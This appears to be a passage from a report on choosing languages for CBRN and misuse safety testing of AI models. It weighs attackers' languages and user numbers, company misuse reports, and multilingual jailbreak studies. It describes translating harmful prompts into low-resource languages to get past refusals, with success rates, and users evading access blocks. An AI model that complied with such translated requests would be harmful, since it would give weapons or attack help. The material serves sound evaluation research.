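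The same is true of some state hackers. ODNI describes North Koreans who use false credentials to get jobs with foreign companies. People who can keep a remote job at an American firm can presumably use a chatbot in English, perhaps with some help from the chatbot itself. Their first language is Korean, but that is weak evidence that they would use a model in Korean.

States may also not use the model under test. A weapons programme has good reason not to type its questions into an American company's product, because the company can read them. China has its own models, including open ones such as Alibaba's Qwen that a laboratory can run on its own machines, and ODNI ranks China as America's most capable competitor in AI. The State Department thinks China could probably use publicly available AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons, but does not say that those tools would be American.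 A Mandarin capability test of a US developer's closed model would therefore be more informative about people in China without access to a state laboratory than about the state, about which it would reveal rather little. The test is more relevant for the developer of an open model, because any government can download the model and remove its refusals.

And a state with a working programme has less to learn in the first place. Its scientists' baseline is high, as the 95% in the example was meant to suggest. (The exception is a state trying to build something new, for which a model might stand in for a specialist it cannot hire.)

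Language could matter more for some people inside state programmes. Besides scientists who read journals, a programme needs technicians, production engineers and maintenance staff, many of whom may know little English. This is most likely in North Korea, since few of its people travel or study abroad. A Korean test written in Seoul might not suit these workers, though, because technical Korean in the South is full of English loanwords that the North avoids. A technician from Hamhung might phrase a question quite differently from the South Koreans who helped build ROK-FORTRESS, the English and Korean benchmark. Harmless chemistry questions are an easy way to test whether that changes a model's answers.

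### Groups and individuals outside governments

Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known armed group to have made chemical weapons, worked in Japanese. The religious sect released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about twenty people in all. It also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its chief chemist and chief biologist had been graduate students at Japanese universities, so they could probably read the English literature in their subjects. The sect also recruited and bought equipment in Russia. An evaluator adding Aum to the table would put most of its share under Japanese, some under English and a little under Russian.

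Al-Qaeda planned and gave orders in Arabic, but a good deal of its weapons research involved English. In 2001 a reporter in Kabul bought a computer that the group's leaders had used. It held a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, summarised English-language books and journal articles on biological and chemical weapons for a colleague. One of the specialists he recruited, a Pakistani microbiologist, wrote to him in English. Another, a Malaysian, had a biology degree from a university in California. With a language model, these people would have asked at least some of their questions in English, even though a list of languages by group would put al-Qaeda under Arabic.

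Islamic State, which made and used crude chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, seems to have done this work mainly in Arabic. It drew on Iraqi specialists, some of whom had worked for Saddam Hussein's government, and it controlled Arabic-speaking territory with universities and factories. Foreign recruits brought other languages. A laptop that Syrian rebels captured in 2014 from a Tunisian member, who had studied chemistry and physics, held files in French, English and Arabic.

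Several of the other well-documented cases involved English. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru made about 750 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food. They ran their commune in English. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that an American army microbiologist had sent them, but he died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. In 2020, a French-speaking woman living in Quebec posted a letter containing ricin to the White House and others to law enforcement officials in Texas. She wrote them in English, so the language of a threat may be a poor guide to the language its author thinks in.

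ODNI believes the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender already living there, and it notes how many of the Islamist plots in 2025 involved teenagers. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have increasingly tried to recruit such people online instead of sending trained attackers. The recruiter may work in Arabic, but the recruit may well ask a model for help in English. Propaganda is also a poor guide to the languages a group's members would use with a model, because groups publish in the languages of the people they hope to reach. Many videos in French would show that a group wants French-speaking recruits, but they wouldn't show which language its chemists use.

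Ranking languages by how many of the armed groups' members speak them would be a worse mistake. ODNI estimates that al-Qaeda has 15,000 to 28,000 members and Islamic State has 12,000 to 18,000, with most of their recent growth in African wars. This method would rank languages such as Somali, Hausa and Kanuri higher. But most of those members are fighting local wars with guns and bombs, and ODNI's figures don't connect them with CBRN weapons. The branches that ODNI considers most likely to support attacks abroad are in Yemen, Syria and South Asia, which would point to Arabic first, followed by languages such as Pashto, Dari and Urdu.

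First languages should matter more for these groups than for states, because their members have less training and less reason to have learned English. A trained chemist in an armed group can probably read an English protocol, but the assistant who has to follow it may not be able to. The assistant may also have a weak baseline, which leaves more room for a model to help, as the earlier uplift example showed. No one has tested this directly. The early uplift trials that Peppin and colleagues compare varied the participants' training, and one recruited fifty people with biology doctorates and fifty undergraduates. Their comparison has a column for expertise but none for language. The trial suggested earlier, of equally trained people with different levels of English, would be the most useful way to fill in the third column of the table.

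### How much a few cases can show

Outside governments, perhaps five serious chemical or biological efforts have enough of a public record to identify their working languages: the Oregon commune, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the anthrax letters. None of them worked in Spanish. If the five were independent draws from all the groups that might make such an attempt, and a share p of those groups worked in Spanish, the chance of seeing no Spanish case would be (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5% until p reaches 45%. The five cases are therefore consistent with Spanish being either rare or quite common among such groups.

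The five cases are not a random sample. Attempts that police stopped early or that failed unnoticed leave little record, and English-speaking researchers find out about English-language cases more easily. The cases also span three decades in which most of the world had no access to good machine translation.

Historical cases would be a biased guide even if there were a hundred of them, because the people who got far enough to enter the record did so without a language model. They disproportionately had scientific training, or access to someone who did, and such people tend to read English. A model would most help people who gave up or never started because they could not get or understand the knowledge they needed. Those people are almost absent from the record, and fewer of them would have known English. Past cases therefore probably overstate how common English would be among future attackers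 who depend on a model, though nobody can say by how much. Evidence from misuse that AI companies have caught on their own services does not have this bias, but it has other flaws.

Aum Shinrikyo also shows how quickly a case can go out of date. In 1995, any list of languages based on recent attacks would have put Japanese near the top. The sect's leaders are now dead, its successors are under surveillance, and no comparable Japanese group has appeared since. Dropping Japanese for that reason would be odd, since nobody expected Aum Shinrikyo either, but one sect does not justify giving the language a high weight forever.

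### Suspicion of speakers

Readers could easily mistake a published list with Arabic, Farsi and Russian near the top for a list of suspect peoples. Someone who sees Arabic marked "high risk" may not ask what the risk is, and Arabic speakers have often been treated as a security problem. A developer might also use the list to decide whose conversations to flag or which questions to refuse, and a nurse in Amman could then get a worse medical answer than a nurse in Ohio.

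The weights describe attackers, not the wider communities that speak the same languages. ODNI's upper estimates add up to 46,000 members of al-Qaeda and Islamic State worldwide. Arabic has roughly 400 million speakers, so even if all of those members spoke Arabic, which is far from true, they would be about one speaker in 9,000, and very few of them have anything to do with chemical or biological weapons. English scores highest in the method, and few people would take that as an accusation against English speakers.

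I find this reply good as far as the arithmetic goes, but it does not cover bias in the choice of attackers.

ODNI's chapter on terrorism deals almost entirely with Islamist groups and Iran's allies. An evaluator who took non-state attackers only from that chapter would leave out a Japanese sect, an Oregon commune and an American army scientist, who together account for most of the documented cases. The list of states comes from a similar source. The Iranian or North Korean government would list other countries, so the evaluator should at least be able to justify including each attacker on grounds other than which government accused it.

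Much also depends on how a developer uses the list. If the developer uses it only to allocate its testing budget, Arabic speakers lose nothing and may gain safeguards that work properly in their language. A developer could make that more likely by publishing which attackers it considered and its reasons for each weight, by keeping the list away from the teams that monitor users, and by checking whether the model refuses harmless questions in the same languages. These precautions would cost little compared with the testing.

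### What the evidence can rank

English comes first under almost any reasonable choice of weights. Lone attackers in English-speaking countries use it, recruits of foreign groups often use it, and scientists in most weapons programmes can read it. For CBRN weapons, Arabic is the strongest candidate for second place. Two organisations that worked mainly in Arabic made documented attempts to obtain such weapons, and both still exist. For their less trained members, an English test might be a poor substitute for an Arabic one.

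The evidence does not support ranking the languages below that. Russian, Mandarin, Korean and Farsi are each the language of a state that the United States accuses of wrongdoing, but their order depends on how much those states' scientists would gain from a foreign model in their own language. As the invented example showed, a difference of one percentage point can decide that order. The case for Russian and Mandarin is stronger for cyberattacks because the attackers are active and well documented, though so much of the work is code that a separate capability test may add little. Armed groups use Pashto, Urdu, Somali, Hausa and Spanish, but there is no public record of serious CBRN work by these groups, which is weak evidence of safety when there are only five cases.

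Entering these languages in a ranked list as ties, and letting the other criteria separate them, would be more honest than giving Farsi a 6 and Korean a 7. Existing evidence could break some of the ties. Court files and captured computers from failed plots often include search histories and notes, which show what language people used when trying to learn something. A researcher who reads the relevant languages could go through a few dozen of these records without handling any weapons information, by recording only the language of each search.

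## Numbers of users and recorded misuse by language

When languages tie on other grounds, an evaluator can choose between them by the number of people who use the model in each. If one user in every 50 million had the will and the means to attempt a catastrophic attack, a language with 50 million users would have one such person on average, and a language with 5 million would have 0.1. If that rate is the same in every language, expected attempts rise in proportion to users, so an evaluator who knew nothing else should start with the larger language.

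That reasoning is nearly sufficient for ordinary product testing. A fault that gives one user in a thousand a wrong medical dose would harm 50,000 people in the larger language and 5,000 in the smaller one, so it makes sense to spend most of the testing budget on the larger. But catastrophic misuse comes from very few people, and they are spread unevenly across languages. At the invented rate above, the chance of at least one attacker is about 10% in the smaller language and 63% in the larger. If a capable armed group is known to work in the smaller language, its chance rises to 100%, above that of the larger.

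User numbers are most useful for lone individuals, whom nobody can list in advance. The invented table of attackers in the previous section put all of them under English. If half of them used English and a tenth used Spanish, English would fall from 20.6 to 16.6 and Spanish would rise from 0 to 0.8. English would still be first, and Spanish would be well below Arabic's 12.6. User numbers therefore matter most when comparing languages with no known attacker.

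### Speakers, internet users and AI users

The order of languages depends a good deal on what the evaluator counts. The speaker numbers below are rough, and published estimates differ by tens of millions. The last column comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The report ranks only the top 25 countries, so the share in any other country is below 30.2%.

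| Language | Native speakers | All speakers | AI use in one country with many speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 950 million | 1.2 billion | China, below 30.2% |
| Spanish | 480 million | 560 million | Spain, 44.2% |
| English | 390 million | 1.5 billion | United States, 31.3% |
| Hindi | 350 million | 600 million | India, below 30.2% |
| Bengali | 240 million | 280 million | Bangladesh, below 30.2% |
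| French | 80 million | 310 million | France, 47.8% |
| Korean | 80 million | 80 million | South Korea, 37.1% |

Mandarin has the most native speakers, and English has the most speakers overall. French and Korean have about the same number of native speakers, but French has almost four times as many speakers in total, largely because of second-language speakers in Africa. Counting only native speakers means assuming that everyone uses a model in their first language. Counting all speakers includes a Senegalese engineer under both Wolof and French, although she may only ever use a model in French. Neither count is quite right, and the better choice depends on which language people use when they want technical help.

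Counting internet users instead of speakers excludes people who couldn't reach a model. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the richer countries of the Global North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. Bengali has about 2.7 times as many native speakers as German, which has roughly 90 million. If Microsoft's averages hold for both languages, Bengali has about 1.9 times as many internet users.

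Counting only AI users narrows Bengali's lead over German again. If two-thirds of each group are of working age, and Bengali speakers use AI at the Global South's average rate of 15.4%, about 25 million of them are users. At Germany's rate of 31.1%, about 19 million German speakers are. The ratio is now 1.3, and if the true rate among Bengali speakers is below about 12%, German has more users. These figures are too rough for a ranking, but they show that a language can lose most of its lead between the first count and the last.

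Country rates of AI use do not show which languages have the most users. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's table at 70.1%, but most people who live there are foreigners, many from South Asia, so its rate is weak evidence of how many people use AI in Arabic. A country with a high rate can also have relatively few users. South Korea has a higher rate than the United States, but the American rate applies to about six times as many people. Multiplying rates by population gives the number of users in a country, but the evaluator must still guess how many of India's users type in Hindi, Tamil or English. Each AI company could avoid this guess by counting the conversations in each language in its own logs.

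Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes an earlier edition of the data. The languages of these three countries were also among the hardest to rank by threat. Our World in Data adds that Microsoft has too little data for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and uses the regional average instead, so the figures are no use for choosing between languages such as Hausa and Amharic.

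User numbers also partly reflect how well a model works in a language. Microsoft reports that the share of South Koreans using AI rose 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and it connects the rise with the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. It makes a similar case for Japan. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's models scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023, and 9 points lower in 2024. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English, though Microsoft compiled the scores from several sources, so a two-point lead means little. Other causes, such as new image tools and government policy, may explain part of the growth. But if better Korean attracts Korean users, a ranking that gives separate points for ability and for users counts the same improvement twice. Last year's user numbers may then also be too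 low for a language in which the new model is much better.

### Blocked countries and uncounted users

A language may need testing even if the developer doesn't offer its service where the language is spoken. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people in both countries use the companies' models through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), foreign phone numbers and resellers.

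Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. It says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A count based on account location would add those customers to the wrong countries. The language of a request is harder to disguise, since someone who wants an answer in Chinese has to ask for one. For blocked countries, a company's counts by language should therefore be more accurate than its counts by country.

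When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, no service logs their use. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a single copy may serve a whole ministry or sit unused. Evaluators worry about some of these uncounted users. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not stop it.

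The developer of an open model has no good user figures, so the number of internet users who speak each language is probably the best substitute. The developer of a closed model can use its own logs, with some allowance for blocked countries.

### What companies report about misuse

AI companies publish reports on users they have banned, which are closer to direct evidence of who misuses models and in what language. The companies often name the language, sometimes because it is what they are most sure of. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes "Korean-language operators" who sought help with malware. Their methods overlapped with those of a campaign against South Korean embassies, but the language alone can't show whether they were in North or South Korea.

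Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is the most detailed. The hackers it describes include Russian speakers, Chinese speakers and two French speakers, one of whom broke into the systems of European political organisations on his own. The surveillance cases are mostly Chinese and Iranian. The influence operations include a Bengali fake-news business run by one person with 29 accounts and a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a similar list of countries: China, North Korea, Russia, Iran and, for influence operations, Saudi Arabia.

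Other evidence supports some of these attributions. Anthropic connects one Russian-speaking hacker with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence. Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment. But the companies keep most of their evidence private, and several of those they accuse are their commercial rivals.

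Many of these operators worked in one language and wanted results in another.

| Operation | Language the operators worked in | Languages they asked the model for |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against American data centres (OpenAI) | Chinese | English, Chinese |
| Campaign against American tariffs and technology (OpenAI) | Chinese | English, Italian, Japanese, Chinese |
| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria (Anthropic) | Chinese | Syrian Arabic, Chinese |
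| Buying restricted goods for Russian defence customers (Anthropic) | Russian | English, Chinese, Russian |
| Impersonating an Iranian activist (Anthropic) | Farsi | Farsi |

The Syrian case was the most extensive. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote his opening messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. He also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes. Anthropic's models refused some of his other requests, such as help with covert interrogation. A test of Chinese or Arabic alone would have missed the model's ability to move between the two languages, which is what made it useful to him.

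Translation probably matters less for CBRN weapons than this record suggests. A propagandist needs text in his victims' language, but someone building a weapon needs instructions he can read himself. The exception is buying materials abroad. The Russian buyer used Claude to write emails to suppliers in English and Chinese that hid who the goods were for. A test of whether a model can help someone obtain restricted materials could reasonably include writing such emails in a supplier's language.

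Several of the banned specialists in the reports worked partly or wholly in their own language. One, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese defence industry, used Claude to draft a proposal of more than 200 pages in Chinese for an anti-torpedo system. An Iranian hacker worked on malware over several sessions in Farsi. The choice of language may reflect the readers more than the writer, because a Chinese procurement office wants a Chinese document. Even so, the fact that specialists read English papers is weaker evidence that they will use English than the previous section suggested.

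There is also less reason than before to assume that weapons specialists would avoid an American company's product. In May 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutes, and one grant application proposed work for a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it doesn't name their countries.

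### What the records miss

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they probably detect more of it in some languages than in others. If English and Amharic each had 100 cases of misuse, and a company caught 40 of the English cases but 10 of the Amharic ones, its records would make misuse look four times as common in English. None of the company reports discussed here gives detection rates by language, so the claim that they differ is an inference from how detection works. Developers train automatic filters on examples, most of which are likely to be in English, and an investigator has to understand a conversation to judge it. The Bengali and Farsi cases show that Anthropic can find misuse in other languages, but not how much it misses.

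A company could measure the gap in detection rates by planting the same simulated misuse in each language and counting how often its systems raise an alarm. Dividing each language's recorded cases by its detection rate would give a better estimate of the true number. In the example, 40 ÷ 0.4 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both give 100. The estimate would be very uncertain for a language with only a few recorded cases, and would still be zero for a language with none.

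The record also depends on where companies look. Anthropic's rules bar accounts in China and Iran, so the company can ban them without proving that the user did anything harmful. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It describes no similar search among American or Brazilian laboratories. Some of its cases began with outside tips, including one from a group that tracks Russian mercenaries and another from OpenAI about Kenya. All of this would put more Russian, Chinese and Farsi in the record even if misuse were equally common everywhere.

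Companies then publish only some of what they find. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them because they were notable or new. In a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned over a year, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. It might well lack that detail for cases in a language that few of its investigators read.

Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that one operation may use several AI models at different stages. Google's investigators found a criminal group with a tool for bypassing two-factor login checks, and they were confident that an AI model had helped write it. They didn't think the model was Google's own Gemini, so Gemini's records presumably wouldn't have revealed the tool.

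The largest gap for CBRN weapons is that almost none of the cases concern them. OpenAI's two cases from June 2026 are both influence operations. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes OpenAI's February cases as scams, influence operations and harassment. Anthropic describes five biological cases but gives no language for any of them. Using the other cases to rank languages for CBRN tests would assume that people who seek these weapons speak the same languages as scammers and propagandists. The assumption is safer for cyberattacks, because those records concern the same danger as the tests.

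So the records are good evidence that people misuse models in a given language, but poor evidence of how often they do. Russian, Mandarin, Korean and Farsi, the four languages tied in the previous section, all appear in the records, so this doesn't break the tie. User numbers would put Mandarin first among the four, but many people in China use Chinese models, so those numbers matter more for a Chinese developer than for an American one. The absence of a language such as Hausa from the published cases should hardly lower its rank.

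Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of its biological cases, since naming a language such as Korean would nearly identify the country. It could still publish how many of the users in those cases wrote mainly in English and how many did not. That count, combined across several companies, would be better evidence for choosing CBRN test languages than all of the fraud and propaganda cases.

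## How safeguards vary between languages

Some models give harmful help more often in languages with less text online. Early tests suggested using this pattern to choose where to test safeguards, but later studies support it for only some models, and a few models fail most often in English.

### Early tests on GPT-4

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but over 50% of the time in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was nearly 80% when an attacker could try several low-resource languages and needed only one to work.

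Two studies from 2024, which Lucas and colleagues also summarise, found that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 19 languages and got harmful content 1% of the time in English and 35% in low-resource languages, with Kamba at 28% and Igbo at 38%. Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as vulnerable in low-resource languages. When they added instructions meant to bring out harmful content, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 81% of the time and GPT-4 did so 41% of the time.

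One likely cause is the way developers train refusals. They often use a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers to help it learn to give better ones. Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that in low-resource languages reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on such scores would learn almost nothing about when to refuse in Hausa.

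*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and mid-2025, and the dominant finding was that models are safer in English. But only 7.7% of the datasets included any language with virtually no digital text, so the review provides little evidence about the languages where the simple rule predicts the worst results. The GPT-4 figures are also old, and developers have had three years to train against this well-known weakness.

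### Twenty-four European languages

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested the rule more directly by checking whether a model answered harmful prompts more often in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl's web pages. The study gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. It used Google Translate for the translations and another model to classify the answers.

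Two of the five models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, gave harmful answers more often in languages with less web text. The effect was much smaller than the early GPT-4 results suggest. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, their equation for GPT-4o implies that a tenfold drop in web text multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 1.4. This would raise a 5% rate of harmful answers to about 7%. A thousandfold drop, roughly the difference between German and Maltese, would raise it from 5% to about 13%.

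The researchers found no clear link for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.1 405B. This is weak evidence that no link exists for Claude and Gemini, because their equations imply failure rates of only about 1% to 3%. At 1%, the 2,400 harmful prompts would produce 24 failures, or one per language, so the study could easily have missed a modest trend. Translation also distorted some results. Of 19 harmful prompts that models answered in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation.

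Harmless prompts gave a more reassuring result, since none of the five models clearly refused more of them in languages with less text.

### The joint test led by Singapore

Singapore's AI safety institute led a larger test with government bodies from eight other places, including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The test, reported in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. It was separate from the institutes' joint test of agents. The full set had 699 prompts in five categories (privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks), with no category for CBRN.

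Human graders marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, and their grade was used when an LLM judge disagreed. The mean acceptable rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the institutes did not reveal which was which. The rate in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the rate in English, so the gap between the two models was about as large as the gap between English and the lowest-scoring language.

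The averages hide larger differences between categories. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English, and at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so the simple rule would not have selected them. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The gap between English and the best language was about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

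Some answers were acceptable for the wrong reason. The French graders describe a case in which the model would have broken its instructions but did no harm because it misread the question. Answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili more often contained made-up or meaningless text. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects answers in other languages.

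The published results come from one run per language. The institutes repeated the test in English and Japanese beforehand and found consistent results, but they did not repeat it in Kiswahili or Telugu. Both models also date from 2024. The test is good evidence that safeguards differ between languages, both on average and within individual categories, but it does not reliably show how a current model would handle a question about nerve agents in Telugu.

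### Separating the causes of a failure

A raw failure rate can't show whether a model has weak safeguards in every language, the prompt is unusually hard to refuse, or the translation changed the question. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with a statistical method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam.

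The researchers, at Stanford University, tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that control how much their answers vary, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese), producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with two human graders 93% and 97% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

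Their equation gives the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The part in square brackets is the model's safety minus the difficulty of the prompt. The example values are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 |
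| θⱼ | How safe the model is in general | 2.0 |
| δⱼL | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) this model is in language L than in English | −0.3 |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English | 0.5 |
| γL | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model | 0.2 |
| τᵢL | Any extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language | 0 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition, so the calculation is 2 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 3, and the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or about 95%. In language L, the calculation is 2 × (1.7 − 0.7) = 2, which gives about 88%. If this prompt were especially hard in language L, with τ at 1, the result would be 0 and the model would respond safely only half the time.

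The data alone can't determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in the same language would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages, assumed that their τ was close to zero, and measured the other prompts against them. The values of τ also depend on which language is the reference, here English. When the researchers tried each of the other languages instead, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared, on average, only a little over half of their entries.

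Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and they tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. One of the 15 largest was for a Swahili question about anthrax. This is only one prompt, but it is a reason not to assume that refusals about weapons carry over to other languages as well as refusals about topics such as discrimination do.

Some of the largest gaps came from translation errors. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming a car, and models gave a "safe" response only 43% of the time, probably because the mistranslated question contained nothing to refuse. Such errors make a language's safeguards look worse than they are. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts they checked, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

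The answers also varied more between repeated attempts in low-resource languages. A single run is therefore least reliable in these languages, where evaluators also have the least other evidence. This unreliability is a problem for the Kiswahili and Telugu results in the joint test.

### Models that fail most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. These were the 16 Grok configurations from xAI, the four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

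The reversal doesn't seem to come from Grok failing to understand the Bengali prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's answers in English and the three low-resource languages and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Removing those answers changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers don't know what causes the reversal. Grok may well be more willing to help in English because xAI trained it to be more helpful in that language, but nobody has tested this.

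The 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 independent models. The 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each, and the DeepSeek configurations are all one model. When the researchers used one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models failed most in English, nearly the same share.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with a different set of prompts, and again 22 configurations failed most in English, this time out of 53. They treat this as confirmation, and it does show that the reversal happens outside one dataset. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed it, and eight GPT configurations now did. The weakest language seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model, so an evaluator can't determine it just once for each developer.

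Many models' safeguards are still weakest in low-resource languages. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese on the first set of prompts. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. Most of the models it covers refused unsafe prompts less often in the African languages, though Amharic and Swahili were among the exceptions. The size of the gap depended on the program used to count refusals, and one that could process longer answers counted more refusals.

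All the models in the Stanford study were closed, and most were smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which worry CBRN evaluators most.

### Predicting an untested language

An evaluator who can't test every language would like to predict the results for the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried this by leaving out one language, fitting the equation to the other nine, and predicting whether each answer in the missing language was safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Across the held-out languages, the AUC averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910.

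That good score doesn't show that the equation can identify the language with the weakest safeguards. δ, γ and τ can't be estimated for a language with no data, and including τ made no difference to the score. The predictions are based on which models are less safe in general and which prompts are hard to refuse in any language, so they can rank the answers within a language almost correctly while getting the overall failure rate badly wrong. For example, if the equation predicts failure rates of 2%, 4% and 6% for three prompts in Zulu and the true rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, the order is right but each true rate is ten times the prediction.

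A high AUC therefore helps an evaluator choose prompts for a new language, since prompts that cause failures in nine languages will probably cause them in a tenth. The evaluator still has to run some prompts in the new language to find out how weak the safeguards are there. Even a small sample would reveal an error as large as the one in the Zulu example. If the true failure rate were 40% and the prediction 4%, 50 typical prompts would produce about 20 failures instead of two.

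The same exercise also produced evidence against any fixed ranking of languages by weakness. When Zhang and colleagues predicted answers from the language's average failure rate alone, the AUC was about 0.53, barely better than guessing. This is probably largely because model families differ in which languages they are weak in, so GPT may be weak in a language where Grok is comparatively strong. A list of "unsafe languages" drawn up for one company's model could mislead the evaluators of another's.

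A developer can use other companies' results on individual prompts to help predict how a new model will respond. How often other model families refused a given prompt in a given language predicted an unseen family's answers with an AUC of 0.863, slightly better than the full equation. Results for individual prompts would therefore be more useful to share than averages.

### Refusals and filters

The studies so far mostly measured trained refusals, but commercial products usually have filters as well. Krasnodębska and colleagues point out that developers build both mainly from English data, but a filter has its own training set and may be weak in different languages from the model it protects.

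The languages a filter is trained on can greatly affect how well it works. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares two filters built on the same underlying model, one trained on English and the other on several languages. The English filter averaged 64.2 across languages and the multilingual one 81.7, on a scale where 100 is best and both missed harm and false alarms lower the score. Some of the English training carried over to other languages, but much of it did not.

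Developers can also train a filter in a few languages and rely on transfer for the rest. The filter in *CREST* (2025) covers 100 languages after training in only 13, chosen to represent groups of similar languages. This gives wide coverage for little effort, but someone still has to check how well the filter works in the other 87. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that a good English score can't replace that check, because a filter may never have been trained on borderline cases in another language.

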